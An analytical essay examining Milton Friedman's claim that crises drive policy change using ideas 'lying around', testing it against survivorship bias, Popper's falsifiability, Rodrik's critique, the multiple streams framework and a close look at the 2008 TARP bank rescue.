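# Survivorship bias and unfalsifiability in explanations of crisis-driven policy adoption

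## What Friedman's thesis claims

Friedman's thesis is the claim that crises produce real policy change and that the change depends on ideas already available. Milton Friedman (1912–2006), an American economist who championed free markets, stated it briefly in a preface to explain why he developed alternatives to existing policies. Advocates of many kinds have since adopted a strategy based on it, in which they draft proposals in advance, keep them in circulation, and wait for an emergency that will make politicians want them.

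Support for Friedman's thesis comes mostly from looking back. A historian or campaigner takes a law that followed a shock, finds an older document containing much the same measure, and concludes that the document made the difference. That may be true, but this method leaves out the older documents that nobody used, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against the thesis.

### The wording and its date

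Friedman argues that inertia, "a tyranny of the status quo", holds public and private arrangements in place. He writes, "Only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change", and says that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He therefore thinks people like himself should develop alternatives to existing policy and keep them available "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

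Sources date the passage differently. The United Nations Development Programme's page *Quote Milton Friedman* gives 1962. Cory Doctorow, the novelist and critic of technology monopolies, gives 1972 in Pluralistic's *Ideas Lying Around* (2023). *Crisis*, an entry in an online collection of quotations, attributes the same words to Friedman's son David and dates them to 1989. The best-documented source is the 1982 reissue of Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Its imprint lists a new preface for that year, and an admiring blog, Chicago Boyz, places the passage there. So does a hostile blog, in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023), which gives pages xiii to xiv. The 1962 date could easily come from the book's original copyright. Doctorow names no publication for 1972, and no comparable evidence supports that date, though an earlier printing could still turn up.

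Doctorow dates the quotation to 1972 and then describes the oil shock of 1973, after which Jimmy Carter adopted a handful of Friedman's measures and Ronald Reagan went much further. In that order, the passage looks like a forecast that came true. If Friedman wrote it for the 1982 preface, with Reagan already in office, the thesis began as an explanation of events he had already watched, some of which had gone his way.

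### The multiple streams framework

Political scientists explain the same pattern with the multiple streams framework, which John Kingdon published in 1984 after studying the US federal government. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, trace it to the "garbage can" theory of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decisions come together partly by accident. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe three streams that run separately most of the time. In the problem stream, politicians' attention shifts abruptly from one problem to the next, often after a sudden event. In the policy stream, civil servants, academics, congressional staff and interest groups work on solutions for years and "soften" them until colleagues find them feasible, affordable and acceptable to the public. In the politics stream, the people in power gain or lose the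 motive to act, perhaps through an election or a swing in the national mood. Major change requires all three to meet within a policy window, a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. Policy entrepreneurs, who have the knowledge, standing and persistence to use that window, then attach their favourite solution to the current problem.

Friedman and Kingdon agree that drafting must come first, because attention shifts faster than anyone can draft a proposal. They disagree about whether change requires a crisis, since in Kingdon's account a change of government can also supply the motive. Cairney and Zahariadis are more pessimistic than Friedman about any one proposal's prospects, because most windows of opportunity close before anybody uses them and policymakers consider few of the almost unlimited solutions available. They add that politicians may give a problem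 sustained attention only when they know a solution exists, in which case a ready proposal can help bring about the "perceived" crisis that later seems to have called for it. Scholars produced 311 substantial applications of Kingdon's framework between 2000 and 2014, which shows that its vocabulary is useful but not that the framework can be tested.

### Four claims in a few lines

Friedman's lines run together four claims, and each can be true or false without settling the rest.

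1. The crisis claim: real change needs a crisis.
2. The prior-existence claim: what governments adopt in a crisis existed beforehand.
3. The preparation claim: being prepared raises a proposal's chance of adoption.
4. The advice: advocates should therefore develop proposals and keep them alive.

Checking any of these claims requires counting specific proposals, because ideas are too broad to count. The idea of regulating banks more strictly, for example, is about as old as banks. A *prepared proposal* is a specific policy measure that somebody set down in a dated document before the crisis began. An *improvised proposal* is a measure that somebody first set down after the crisis began. A *passed-over proposal* is a prepared proposal that was relevant to the crisis but that the government did not adopt after it. These labels depend on when the crisis started, so the researcher has to fix the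 starting date before sorting the proposals. A bank-rescue plan from the spring of 2008 is prepared if the financial crisis began with the fall of Lehman Brothers that September, but improvised if it began when credit markets seized up in the summer of 2007.

Friedman claims that a crisis is necessary for real change, not that every crisis leads to reform. A large reform in quiet times would therefore contradict his claim, but a crisis that leads to nothing would not. Bryan Caplan, another libertarian economist, holds nearly the opposite view. *Having "ideas that are lying around"*, a web page on the uses of Friedman's passage, quotes Caplan's view that reason gets its best hearing "when things are running smoothly" and the public is calm enough to think. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a 2025 post on applying the thesis to AI policy, accepts Friedman's framing "at about 90%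 strength" but doubts that only a crisis can produce real change. A commenter on the post offers the second Trump administration as a counterexample, saying it made many changes far outside the previous range of respectable opinion without an immediate emergency.

The prior-existence claim can hold without the crisis claim. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, recommend drafting international agreements in advance. They cite as precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. A US-led draft was complete years before governments agreed to it. The amendment is a good example of a measure that existed beforehand but a poor example of crisis-driven change, because by their account the draft had been waiting for political alignment.

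Prior existence also does not establish that preparation helps. Suppose a river floods a province, and ministers have 200 proposals to choose from. Engineers, insurers and campaigners wrote 180 of these before the flood, and officials wrote the other 20 in the weeks afterwards. Ministers adopt nine of the old proposals and one of the new, which is one in twenty of each group. The prior-existence claim holds for nine of the ten adopted measures, but the preparation claim is false, because old proposals were no more likely to be adopted than new ones. Most of the adopted measures were old because most of the available proposals were old. A historian who traced only the ten adopted measures back to their origins could mistakenly conclude that preparation had helped.

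With different numbers, the preparation claim could be true. But Friedman's verb is "depend", and a higher adoption rate among prepared proposals (the share that governments adopt within a stated period) would not by itself show dependence. Rich and well-connected groups can afford to prepare proposals, and they can also get proposals adopted by other means. The preparation claim implies that the same measure, with the same backers, would have been less likely to be adopted if nobody had written it down in time.

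For the advice to be sound, preparation must also help enough to justify the years it takes, and help more than other uses of the same effort would. Fabio Rojas, a sociologist quoted in *Having "ideas that are lying around"* on campaigning for open borders, would use incidents mainly to bring people together and gather resources, and does not expect them to transform a movement's fortunes. Mike Perry, quoted on the same page, wants the technology industry to have arguments ready against the bad laws that a panic might produce. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build up expertise, information and flexible legal powers before AI regulation becomes urgent. They distrust detailed rules written early because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. All three proposals involve preparation, but only Perry's arguments much resemble a stock of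 alternative policies, and they are meant to stop measures. Rivals may prepare too, and another commenter on the 2025 post warns policymakers to expect "plenty of pre-prepared binders" when a crisis comes. If every faction has a binder, having one may be no advantage, although lacking one could still be a handicap.

### Who relies on it

People with opposing politics accept the thesis. Chicago Boyz contributors quote it and expect coming crises to open the way for the reforms they favour. Vipul Naik, a libertarian advocate of open borders, has described creating ideas for others to pick up as one goal of libertarian campaigning. On the other side, *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* treats the passage as a master tutoring his disciples and refers readers to Naomi Klein, the Canadian critic of neoliberalism. Doctorow calls Friedman a monster but says he was right about this, and offers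 his own proposals against entertainment and technology monopolies as ideas to leave lying around for the next emergency.

AI policy writers now rely on Friedman's thesis too. Chatham House presents crisis as perhaps the only politically feasible route to rapid progress on global AI governance. *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), a student's column in The Progressive, calls for legislation "on the shelf" that Congress could pass as soon as the chance comes. *You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a 2026 memo whose title refers to the last weeks before Covid-19 took over politics, describes the expectation of such a crisis as common in the field.

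Doctorow and Friedman's admirers can all point to measures that Friedman had long promoted and that governments adopted after the 1970s, though they disagree about whether adopting them was good. Their agreement on Friedman's thesis would be more impressive if they had not mostly looked at the same evidence. Doctorow does not ask what plans other economists had ready in 1973, or how many of those plans Carter and Reagan ignored.

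### Survivorship bias and falsifiability

Leaving out the ignored plans is a case of *survivorship bias*, the error that comes from studying only the cases that survived a selection. For example, a street from 1750 may look better built than one from 1970 because the shoddy houses of 1750 have since fallen down or been demolished. People who conclude that builders used to be more skilled are comparing the best houses of one century with all the houses of another.

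Adopted proposals are easier to trace than those passed over. A statute has sponsors, hearings, a drafting history and people who claim credit for the idea. A passed-over proposal may have left only a report on a think tank's website, and a researcher who starts from the statute and works backwards will never find it. Cairney and Zahariadis describe a vast supply of solutions, few of which survive, which suggests that this method misses a great many proposals.

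A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it. "The bus leaves at 8.15 on weekdays" is falsifiable because anyone can go to the stop and check. "The bus leaves when it is ready" is not, because it fits any departure time. A loose reading of Friedman's thesis is closer to the second claim. If a reform happens in calm times, a defender can say that somebody must have perceived a crisis, or that the change was not a "real" one. If ministers ignored a proposal, the defender can say that its crisis has not come yet. Friedman's wording permits all of these replies. A falsifiable version would need definitions and deadlines that he did not supply.

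### Which evidence bears on which claim

Testing the crisis claim requires comparing how often governments make large reforms in crisis and in calm, using a definition of "large" that the researcher chose without knowing the results. Stories of reform after disasters cannot provide this comparison, however many there are, because they don't cover calm years.

Case histories of adopted policies are the right evidence for testing the prior-existence claim. Once researchers have reliable dates and a stated standard for how closely the old measure must resemble the new one, the claim is a question of fact. It is the only one of the four claims that researchers can settle with such histories alone.

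Testing the claim that preparation helps a proposal get adopted requires evidence on the proposals that governments passed over. With complete lists of the available proposals, researchers can compare adoption rates. They can come closer to isolating the effect of preparation by comparing similar crises in which one government had a prepared proposal and another did not (matched cases). Within a single crisis, they can ask what would have happened without the prepared text (a counterfactual), or search drafts, minutes and diaries for the evidence they would expect to find if a rival explanation were true (process tracing).

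The most useful evidence for judging the advice starts from what an advocate knows before a crisis, when it is unclear which proposal will win. A proposal register, a dated list of proposals that somebody fixes in advance and scores afterwards, would provide this evidence. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* already urges advocates to publish their predictions and proposals early so that they can point back to them when a crisis comes. A researcher could use the same documents, provided that someone also checks the ones nobody wants to cite.

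## Whether the thesis can be proved wrong

Taken literally, Friedman's first sentence predicts that no real change will ever happen without a crisis. The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought scientific theories should make risky predictions like this one. He argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory has content only if it rules something out, and that it has more content the more it rules out. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he criticized the psychological theories of Freud and Adler for ruling out too little. Each could easily explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. Popper thought this was the theories' main weakness, although their admirers saw it as a strength.

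Friedman's thesis could be falsifiable in Popper's sense if its terms kept the same meaning from one case to the next, but four of them are hard to use consistently.

### Four elastic expressions

The phrase "actual or perceived" makes it possible to link almost any reform to a crisis. Smoking kills people steadily, and no obvious equivalent of a bank run or a flood preceded the long series of laws against it. But as Cairney noted in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018), tobacco-control campaigners generated a sense of crisis by describing smoking as an epidemic, so a defender of the thesis can count all of those laws as crisis-driven. Campaigners for most causes call their problem a crisis to get attention, so a historian who looks for a perceived crisis will usually find one. A defender can also explain away an undoubted disaster that produces no reform by saying that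 politicians can't have perceived it as a crisis, or that the window was not really open.

Friedman was right to include perceptions, because ministers act on what they believe. Researchers can keep perception in the thesis if they measure it separately from the reform. For example, they could use a regular poll question about the country's most important problem and decide in advance what share of answers counts as a crisis.

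The thesis sets no minimum size for "real" change. In their 1994 comparison of economic reforms in many countries, John Williamson and Stephan Haggard named Australia, Colombia and Portugal as places that had reformed without a crisis. In the same volume, the economist Max Corden explained that Australia's reforms were less dramatic than New Zealand's because conditions in Australia had never become as bad. Australia can therefore count against the thesis, because it reformed without a crisis, or for it, because its milder troubles led to milder reforms that fell short of "real" change. Both descriptions may be accurate, and a defender who chooses the minimum after looking at Australia can always choose one just above what Australia did.

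The phrase "lying around" doesn't specify how early a proposal must have existed, how detailed it must have been or who must have known about it, and this invites a double standard. When a government adopts a measure, a defender of the thesis may accept one paragraph in an obscure pamphlet as its earlier version. When a government passes over a proposal, the same defender may ask for much more, such as a costed bill with supporters in the ministry, and conclude that the idea was not ready. Either standard would be reasonable if the defender applied it to every proposal. Applying the lax one to adopted measures and the strict one to rejected proposals guarantees that the defender will find an earlier version of every adopted measure and will never find a ready proposal that failed.

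As Popper pointed out, failing to find something cannot refute a bare claim that it exists, because it may exist somewhere else. The claim that a law had an earlier version has this problem. If a researcher reads think-tank reports for a year without finding one, a defender can reply that it is in a conference paper, or that a civil servant had it in a drawer. The claim becomes testable once both sides agree on which archives to search and accept that a measure with no match in them counts as improvised.

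Friedman's phrase "depend on" does not specify how large the effect is. On the weakest reading, his claim is true by logic, since no government can adopt a measure that nobody has thought of. On the strongest, it means that the government would have done something quite different if the prepared text had not existed. If, after a hundred crises, the adoption rate were 6 per cent for prepared proposals and 5 per cent for improvised ones, an advocate could call that dependence. The advocate's funder could reasonably call the difference too small to justify ten years of drafting, and Friedman's wording would not settle the disagreement.

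If a defender may stretch the meaning of all four expressions as needed, the thesis rules out only a large reform that nobody at the time called urgent and that resembles no earlier document anywhere. It is hard to imagine anyone finding such a reform, or proving that they had.

### Which repairs are legitimate

Defenders of the thesis may still make some repairs to it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague in London, pointed out that scientists rarely abandon a good theory over one awkward result, and are often right not to. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried the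 same repair for Mercury, whose orbit also differed from the prediction, by proposing a planet close to the Sun called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but no such planet exists.

Both repairs were respectable because astronomers could test each one by pointing a telescope at a particular place. In his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos called a series of repairs progressive if they predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only account for failures that have already happened.

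The usual defences of Friedman's thesis may be testable or untestable, depending on the evidence used to support them. One defence is that a proposal failed because the policy window was not really open. This is untestable if the only evidence that the window was closed is the proposal's failure. But if the window was closed, ministers should also have adopted little else on the same subject in those months, whoever wrote it. If they passed three rival measures in that time, the window was open and the defence is wrong.

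The claim that a passed-over idea "was not ready" can also be turned into a prediction. Researchers could remove the names and dates from a mix of adopted and passed-over proposals and ask specialists to score how well each is drafted and costed. If readiness explains the difference, the adopted proposals should score higher. Specialists will recognise the famous ones, so the test would work better with proposals from a country they don't know well. The claim that an idea's "crisis has not come yet" becomes testable once its advocates set a deadline, though few would want to.

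### Rodrik's objection

Economists had their own version of the crisis claim by the 1990s, when governments in Latin America and elsewhere had cut tariffs, privatised industries and brought down inflation after years of economic trouble. In a 1996 survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Dani Rodrik called the idea that crisis prompts reform the most persistent theme in the literature on the politics of economic policy, but objected that it contains "a strong element of tautology". Reform after a crisis is "no more surprising than smoke following fire", he wrote, because governments consider reform only when their current policies seem to be failing, and a crisis is an extreme case of policies failing.

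Rodrik called the hypothesis that crises cause reform "virtually nonfalsifiable", because when a country in crisis fails to reform, supporters of the hypothesis say that the crisis was not yet severe enough. His example was Luiz Carlos Bresser Pereira, briefly Brazil's finance minister in 1987, who said that President Sarney had not backed his budget package because the crisis did not yet seem serious. Rodrik thought this might well be true but of little use for explanation or prediction. He wanted to know why South Korea's politicians changed course at the first sign of trouble while Brazil's went to the brink of hyperinflation several times.

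His own figures show how hard it would be to set a threshold for "severe enough" afterwards. Annual inflation before stabilisation was above 23,000 per cent in Bolivia, about 2,100 per cent in Brazil, 159 per cent in Mexico and 16 per cent in India. A defender could fairly reply that India's trouble in 1991 was a shortage of foreign currency. But choosing the indicator separately for each country, after seeing which ones reformed, is another way to ensure that a crisis can be found for every reform.

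Rodrik's first complaint, that the crisis claim is circular, is weaker than it looks. Williamson and Haggard found three examples of reform without crisis, which Rodrik cites in a footnote, so such reform is not impossible by definition. The claim becomes circular only when "crisis" means little more than "policies have visibly failed". Researchers can avoid this by choosing shocks they can identify without judging policy, such as an earthquake of a given magnitude or a fall in the world price of a country's main export. Rodrik's second complaint, about severity, applies to any version of the claim that sets no threshold beforehand.

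He also noticed that a government's response cannot be predicted from the crisis alone. Latin American governments balanced their budgets, which their crises required, but they also opened their markets to imports. He argued that trade policy had done little to cause the crises, and some of the tariff cuts even made stabilisation harder by reducing tax revenue. Part of his explanation was that economists, and above all the World Bank, had been recommending these policies as a package. This partly supports the second half of Friedman's thesis, although he criticised the first half.

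Rodrik defined a "political cost-benefit ratio" as the income that a reform moves from one group to another, divided by the efficiency gain for the whole economy. For a tariff cut, the ratio is roughly 1/(*m* × *e* × *t*), where *m* is the share of imports in consumption of the affected goods, *e* is how strongly import demand responds to price, and *t* is the tariff rate. With *m* = 0.2, *e* = 2 and *t* = 0.5, the ratio is 5, so politicians must take five pesos from some people and give them to others for each peso the country gains. Few would choose to do this in a normal year. But if they combine the tariff cut with a plan to end very high inflation that raises everybody's income by 10 per cent, the ratio for the whole package falls well below 1.

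Unlike Friedman's wording, Rodrik's account implies two predictions that a researcher could test and find false. Costly reforms should pass when governments bundle them with a rescue and stall when governments offer them separately. A deeper crisis should also allow governments to add more controversial measures to the rescue.

### The same argument about policy windows

Political scientists have had a similar dispute over the multiple streams framework, in which policy change requires a problem, a ready solution and favourable politics to coincide in a "policy window". In 2007 Paul Sabatier, a leading theorist of the policy process, complained that the framework was hard to falsify because it had no explicit hypotheses and its parts were too fluid. In 2018 Cairney made the related criticism that the framework's flexible metaphor explained both its popularity and its weakness, because most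 scholars use the framework superficially, without explaining what the metaphor means or connecting its concepts to their evidence.

He relied on a 2016 meta-review by Michael Jones and colleagues, *A River Runs Through It*, which found that scholars shared a vocabulary but did not all define its terms the same way. *From policy theory to application*, a draft guide for case studies by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, reports that a later review found a different definition of the European Union's political stream in every study it covered. Even two hundred such studies would not amount to a test, because their findings can't contradict each other if one scholar takes the political stream to mean national governments and another the European Parliament.

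Herweg and colleagues answer Sabatier with a core hypothesis that a subject becomes more likely to reach the government's agenda if a policy window opens, the three streams are ready, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. If a window opens but one of the other conditions is missing, change should be less likely, so finding that subjects reached the agenda just as often without a ready proposal as with one would count against the hypothesis. However, the hypothesis concerns attention, and a government can pay attention to a subject for years without adopting any proposal. Confirming it would therefore still leave Friedman's preparation claim open.

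The thesis can be tested only if a researcher can decide that a window was open, or a stream ready, without knowing what happened next. Some of the rules in the guide allow this. A window opens in politics when the government or parliament changes, or when the national mood shifts, and a researcher could date most of these windows from elections, ministerial appointments and opinion polls. But the appointment of a single new minister counts, so in many countries a window would be open much of the time.

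Windows that open because of a problem are harder to date. They require a worsening indicator, a disaster or a visibly failing programme, and policymakers must also think the problem important, usually because it threatens their re-election. The guide's example is Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, who had promised to reduce unemployment to a stated number but took up the issue only half a year before the next election. Reimut Zohlnhöfer's evidence that Schröder acted out of fear of defeat includes remarks by Peter Hartz, who led the commission that worked out the reforms. Hartz is a good witness to why those reforms happened, but a reform that never happened usually has no commission and no comparable witness, so this kind of evidence is mostly available for windows that led to reform.

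Some of the tests for readiness come close to containing the result they are meant to explain, which is that the subject gets the government's attention. The guide treats the political stream as ready when a key figure, such as the responsible minister, actively supports the proposal and is willing to assemble a majority for it. If the minister is already looking for votes, the subject already has some of the government's attention. A solution counts as ready if it is technically feasible, tolerable in cost, compatible with people's values and welcome to decision-makers. Engineers and accountants could judge feasibility and cost from the document alone, but the easiest way to find out whether decision-makers welcomed a proposal is to see what they did with it.

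The guide acknowledges that looking only at successes is a problem and calls for more studies of windows that opened and closed without any change. It praises Zahariadis's own study of British Rail, which John Major's government privatised in 1993. The study covers six earlier windows, between 1974 and 1992, in which the sale might have happened. Such studies are especially important because the hypothesis is worded as "more likely". One window without change can't contradict a claim about likelihood, so a case study of one reform, which is what most scholars write, can illustrate the hypothesis but can hardly refute it.

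### What later work has added

A fuller guide, *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis (2024), accepts the complaints about loose definitions and responds with shared hypotheses and research practices. DeLeo and colleagues also found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework's main texts, and judged that 334 of them applied it. Applications rose from 19 in 2014 to 59 in 2022. They counted any article whose abstract said it applied, tested or examined the framework, so the total includes illustrations as well as tests and doesn't show how many studies could have proved the framework wrong.

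Better rules also help only if scholars use them. In *Kingdon's multiple streams framework*, Cairney (2024) argues that more direction and rigour will appeal to a small core of specialists but not to the large periphery of scholars, who may know only Kingdon's book. *Theoretical advances in the scholarship of policy entrepreneurship* (2025), an introduction to a set of articles on policy entrepreneurs, still lists rigorous methods for identifying these people among the tasks for future research. Without such methods, a historian can find the person who worked hardest for a successful reform and name that person as the entrepreneur the theory required.

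More promisingly, scholars have begun to test the multiple streams framework where failures leave a record. Rob DeLeo and Chow's *Testing the Multiple Streams Framework in US state legislatures* (2025), for example, appears in a 2026 collection from the journal Policy & Politics. State legislatures suit such tests because they keep dated texts of failed bills as well as passed ones, and fifty states provide many more policy windows than one national government.

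The latest repair to the theory concerns crises for which nobody has a solution ready. The framework requires a solution to exist before politicians turn to the problem, but Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argue that governments sometimes act without one. When a problem is so new that experts lack basic facts about it, as in the first weeks of Covid-19, there may be no worked-out proposal to adopt. Politicians then use "ad-hoc solutions" based on rules of thumb, such as the precautionary principle, which favours restricting a new thing until somebody shows that it is safe. The paper's example is Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops.

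This could be a good repair by Lakatos's standard, because Hemesath and Wenzelburger add testable predictions to the original framework. They expect that when facts are scarce, a proposal's fit with public values will matter more than its technical feasibility, and trusted experts will have unusual influence over what counts as a problem. They also expect the measures adopted to be broader and cruder than usual. As knowledge accumulates, sweeping measures should become less viable and small adjustments more viable.

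The extension would become unfalsifiable if researchers rated a crisis as highly uncertain because governments had improvised in it. They would then count every adopted old proposal as a success for the original framework and every improvised one as a success for the extension, so no response to any crisis could count against either. To prevent this, someone has to rate how much experts knew at the start of the crisis, using documents from that time, before learning what the government did.

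Improvised measures of this kind are also awkward for Friedman's thesis. A defender could point out that the precautionary principle had been "lying around" for decades, but it is a principle, not a specific measure.

The replies to Sabatier have made the framework partly testable. Researchers can now code elections, disasters, costs and feasibility without knowing the outcome. They could code policymakers' attitudes the same way if they used only documents written before the decision, but few have done so.

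### The claims in a form that could fail

Friedman's thesis needs the same treatment, which is easier here because each claim involves fewer concepts. The table below restates the crisis, prior-existence and preparation claims.

The two-year period and the other numbers are arbitrary, but they have to be fixed before anybody looks at the results. The table also uses a weaker version of the crisis claim, that large reforms are more frequent in a crisis. If Williamson and Haggard's account of Australia, Colombia and Portugal is right, the original form, "only a crisis", is already false, but the weaker version is still worth testing. The table also allows a few improvised measures among many old ones, since these would not trouble a reasonable defender of the prior-existence claim.

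| Claim | Definition | Date rule | Rival explanation | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crisis:** large reforms are more frequent in crises than in calm times | A crisis is a shock that passes a threshold, set in advance, on a named indicator. A reform is large if specialists rate it so from the text of the law, without its date or history. | A crisis begins when the indicator passes the threshold and ends two years later. All other time is calm. | New governments bring both reform and talk of crisis. | Large reforms are at least as frequent per year in calm times, or the difference disappears when researchers compare governments equally new to office. |
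| **Prior existence:** most measures adopted in a crisis existed beforehand | A measure existed if a document in an agreed set of archives proposes the same action, for the same target, by the same kind of body. | The document must carry a date before the crisis began. Later revisions don't count. | Governments improvise, and historians later find vague ancestors. | A full search of the agreed archives finds no match for at least half of the adopted measures. |
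| **Preparation:** being prepared raises a proposal's chance of adoption | Prepared and improvised proposals both come from complete lists. Adoption means that the main provisions became law or official policy. | The list of prepared proposals closes the day before the crisis begins. Every proposal has two years, counted from the start of the crisis or from its own publication if that is later. | Rich and well-connected backers are better at both preparing proposals and winning adoption. | Among proposals with similar backers, and with enough of them to detect a difference, the adoption rate of prepared proposals is less than five percentage points above that of improvised ones. |

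## Case histories of adopted policies

Most of the evidence that people offer for Friedman's thesis consists of stories about laws that passed. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a 2026 post by gabsherm that opens a series on AI policy, is a typical example. It argues that advocates worried about AI could influence the response to a future AI disaster if they prepared more, and supports this with three American laws: the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion bank rescue of October 2008; a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which drew on the work of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission; and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. In each case gabsherm finds proposals older than the crisis, and concludes that existing proposals, established relationships and trusted people determine the content of crisis legislation "almost entirely".

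gabsherm calls the argument a hypothesis and plans to test it in later posts, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished study. But Doctorow and Friedman's admirers reason in the same way about the 1970s, and the reasoning has the same gap whoever uses it.

### How to find an ancestor

A historian who starts from a law and searches older documents for its ancestor will nearly always find one, and can then describe the years in between as a period of waiting. Suppose 1,000 banking proposals are in circulation when a crisis begins, and the historian accepts any that shares the new law's general approach. If each proposal has a 1 in 200 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99 per cent. If the historian instead requires the same action, for the same target, by the same kind of body, and each proposal's chance of matching drops to 1 in 10,000,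 the chance of finding an ancestor is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or less than 10 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because think tanks copy one another and real proposals are therefore not independent. But the chance of finding an ancestor depends heavily on the standard of resemblance, which few historians state.

With the loose standard, the historian would also have found a precursor for almost any other law the government might have passed instead. Finding one is therefore very weak evidence about why this law passed. It doesn't even show that the law came from the precursor, because two people can have the same idea separately. To call a document the source of a law, a historian has to show that somebody involved in writing the law had read it or had heard about it from someone who had.

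### One history, three possible worlds

Even a strict and honest search through the histories of adopted policies can't test the claim that preparing a proposal helps it get adopted. Suppose a government adopts 20 measures after a crisis, and a historian establishes that 16 were prepared proposals and four were improvised. Whether this is strong evidence for the claim depends on how many proposals of each kind the government could have chosen from.

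| Proposals available | Adoption rate of prepared proposals | Adoption rate of improvised proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 800 prepared, 200 improvised | 16 of 800 = 2% | 4 of 200 = 2% |
| 400 prepared, 600 improvised | 16 of 400 = 4% | 4 of 600 = 0.67% |
| 950 prepared, 50 improvised | 16 of 950 = 1.7% | 4 of 50 = 8% |

Suppose 1,000 proposals were available and 20 were adopted, of which 16 had been prepared in advance and 4 were improvised. If 800 of the 1,000 were prepared, preparation made no difference to a proposal's chance of adoption. If 400 were prepared, prepared proposals were six times as likely to be adopted as improvised ones. If 950 were prepared, they were only about a fifth as likely. A historian who studies only the 20 adopted measures can't tell which case is true, because those measures are the same in all three.

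The historian has measured P(prepared | adopted), the probability that a measure was prepared, given that the government adopted it. It is 80 per cent throughout. An advocate who is deciding whether to spend years on a draft needs P(adopted | prepared), the probability that the government will adopt a measure, given that somebody prepared it. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(adopted | prepared) = P(prepared | adopted) × P(adopted) / P(prepared)

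Suppose a government adopts 20 of 1,000 proposals, and 16 of those 20 (80 per cent) were prepared in advance. If 400 of the 1,000 proposals were prepared, a prepared proposal had a 4 per cent chance of adoption (16/400). If 950 were prepared, the chance was 1.7 per cent (16/950). Case histories of adopted policies can provide the 80 per cent figure, but they can't provide a prepared proposal's chance of adoption, because calculating it also requires counting the prepared proposals that were never adopted.

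Preparation is correlated with success in this example only if prepared proposals made up less than 80 per cent of all proposals. In a field where think tanks and officials have been writing for decades, their share could easily be higher. But a rejected improvised proposal may have been only a suggestion in a phone call, so researchers will probably undercount those too. If they found only 50 of 600 improvised proposals, they would wrongly conclude that improvising worked better.

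### The three-page proposal

The bank rescue is the most striking of gabsherm's three examples. According to gabsherm, Congress built TARP's terms largely around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted "months before the crisis hit". The people who worked on the rescue give a different account, which involves two documents.

Phillip Swagel, then a senior economist at the Treasury, wrote the earlier document, a memo of emergency options, with his colleague Neel Kashkari after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. Swagel (2009) recalls that the memo, which officials called the "break the glass" plan, went through more than a dozen versions in March and April. It contained four options: buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a $500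 billion fund. McCormick (2023), in *Break the Glass*, quotes Kashkari's later description of the memo as ten pages long, with "No details, just concepts".

The three-page proposal asked Congress for legislation and $700 billion. Swagel writes that the Treasury sent it on Saturday 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Fact Sheet* (2008) on the proposed powers carries the same date. Jester, Nason and Norton, who also worked on the rescue, give 18 September in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018). They may be counting from the evening of the 18th, when, according to Swagel, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke asked congressional leaders for the powers in person.

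None of these sources gives the exact date the three pages were written. Treasury staff were still working out options with the Federal Reserve late on 17 September, so they were most likely written between then and the 20th. An earlier draft may have existed, but neither Swagel nor Jester and colleagues mention one. gabsherm seems to have treated the September request as if it were as old as the spring memo.

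Correcting the date changes what the example supports. Swagel says that the enacted law was much longer than the original request but kept its core provision, broad authority to buy $700 billion of assets. gabsherm is therefore right that a short document set the terms of the negotiation. But if officials wrote it that week, it was an improvised proposal, and it succeeded because the Treasury could write the opening text, which outside advocates can rarely do. gabsherm acknowledges that all three laws came from relationships inside government, which makes them weak evidence for a strategy aimed at people outside it.

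The spring memo supports the example only if the crisis began after the spring of 2008, but Swagel dates its first phase from August 2007. In any case, the memo listed concepts without details, so it was hardly a specific policy measure.

The memo's breadth is a further problem. In the days after Congress passed the law on 3 October, the Treasury set aside its plan to buy mortgage assets and decided to put money directly into banks. It could do this because, as *TARP Implementation* explains, the request had covered only mortgage-related assets, but the enacted law added a second, much wider definition of what the Treasury could buy. A historian can trace the capital programme to the spring memo, since buying stakes in banks was one of its four options. But the historian could also have cited the memo if the Treasury had bought mortgage assets as planned, insured them, or refinanced mortgages.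 Only a policy unlike any of the four options, such as the car-industry rescue that the Treasury funded under the same law, could not have been traced to the memo.

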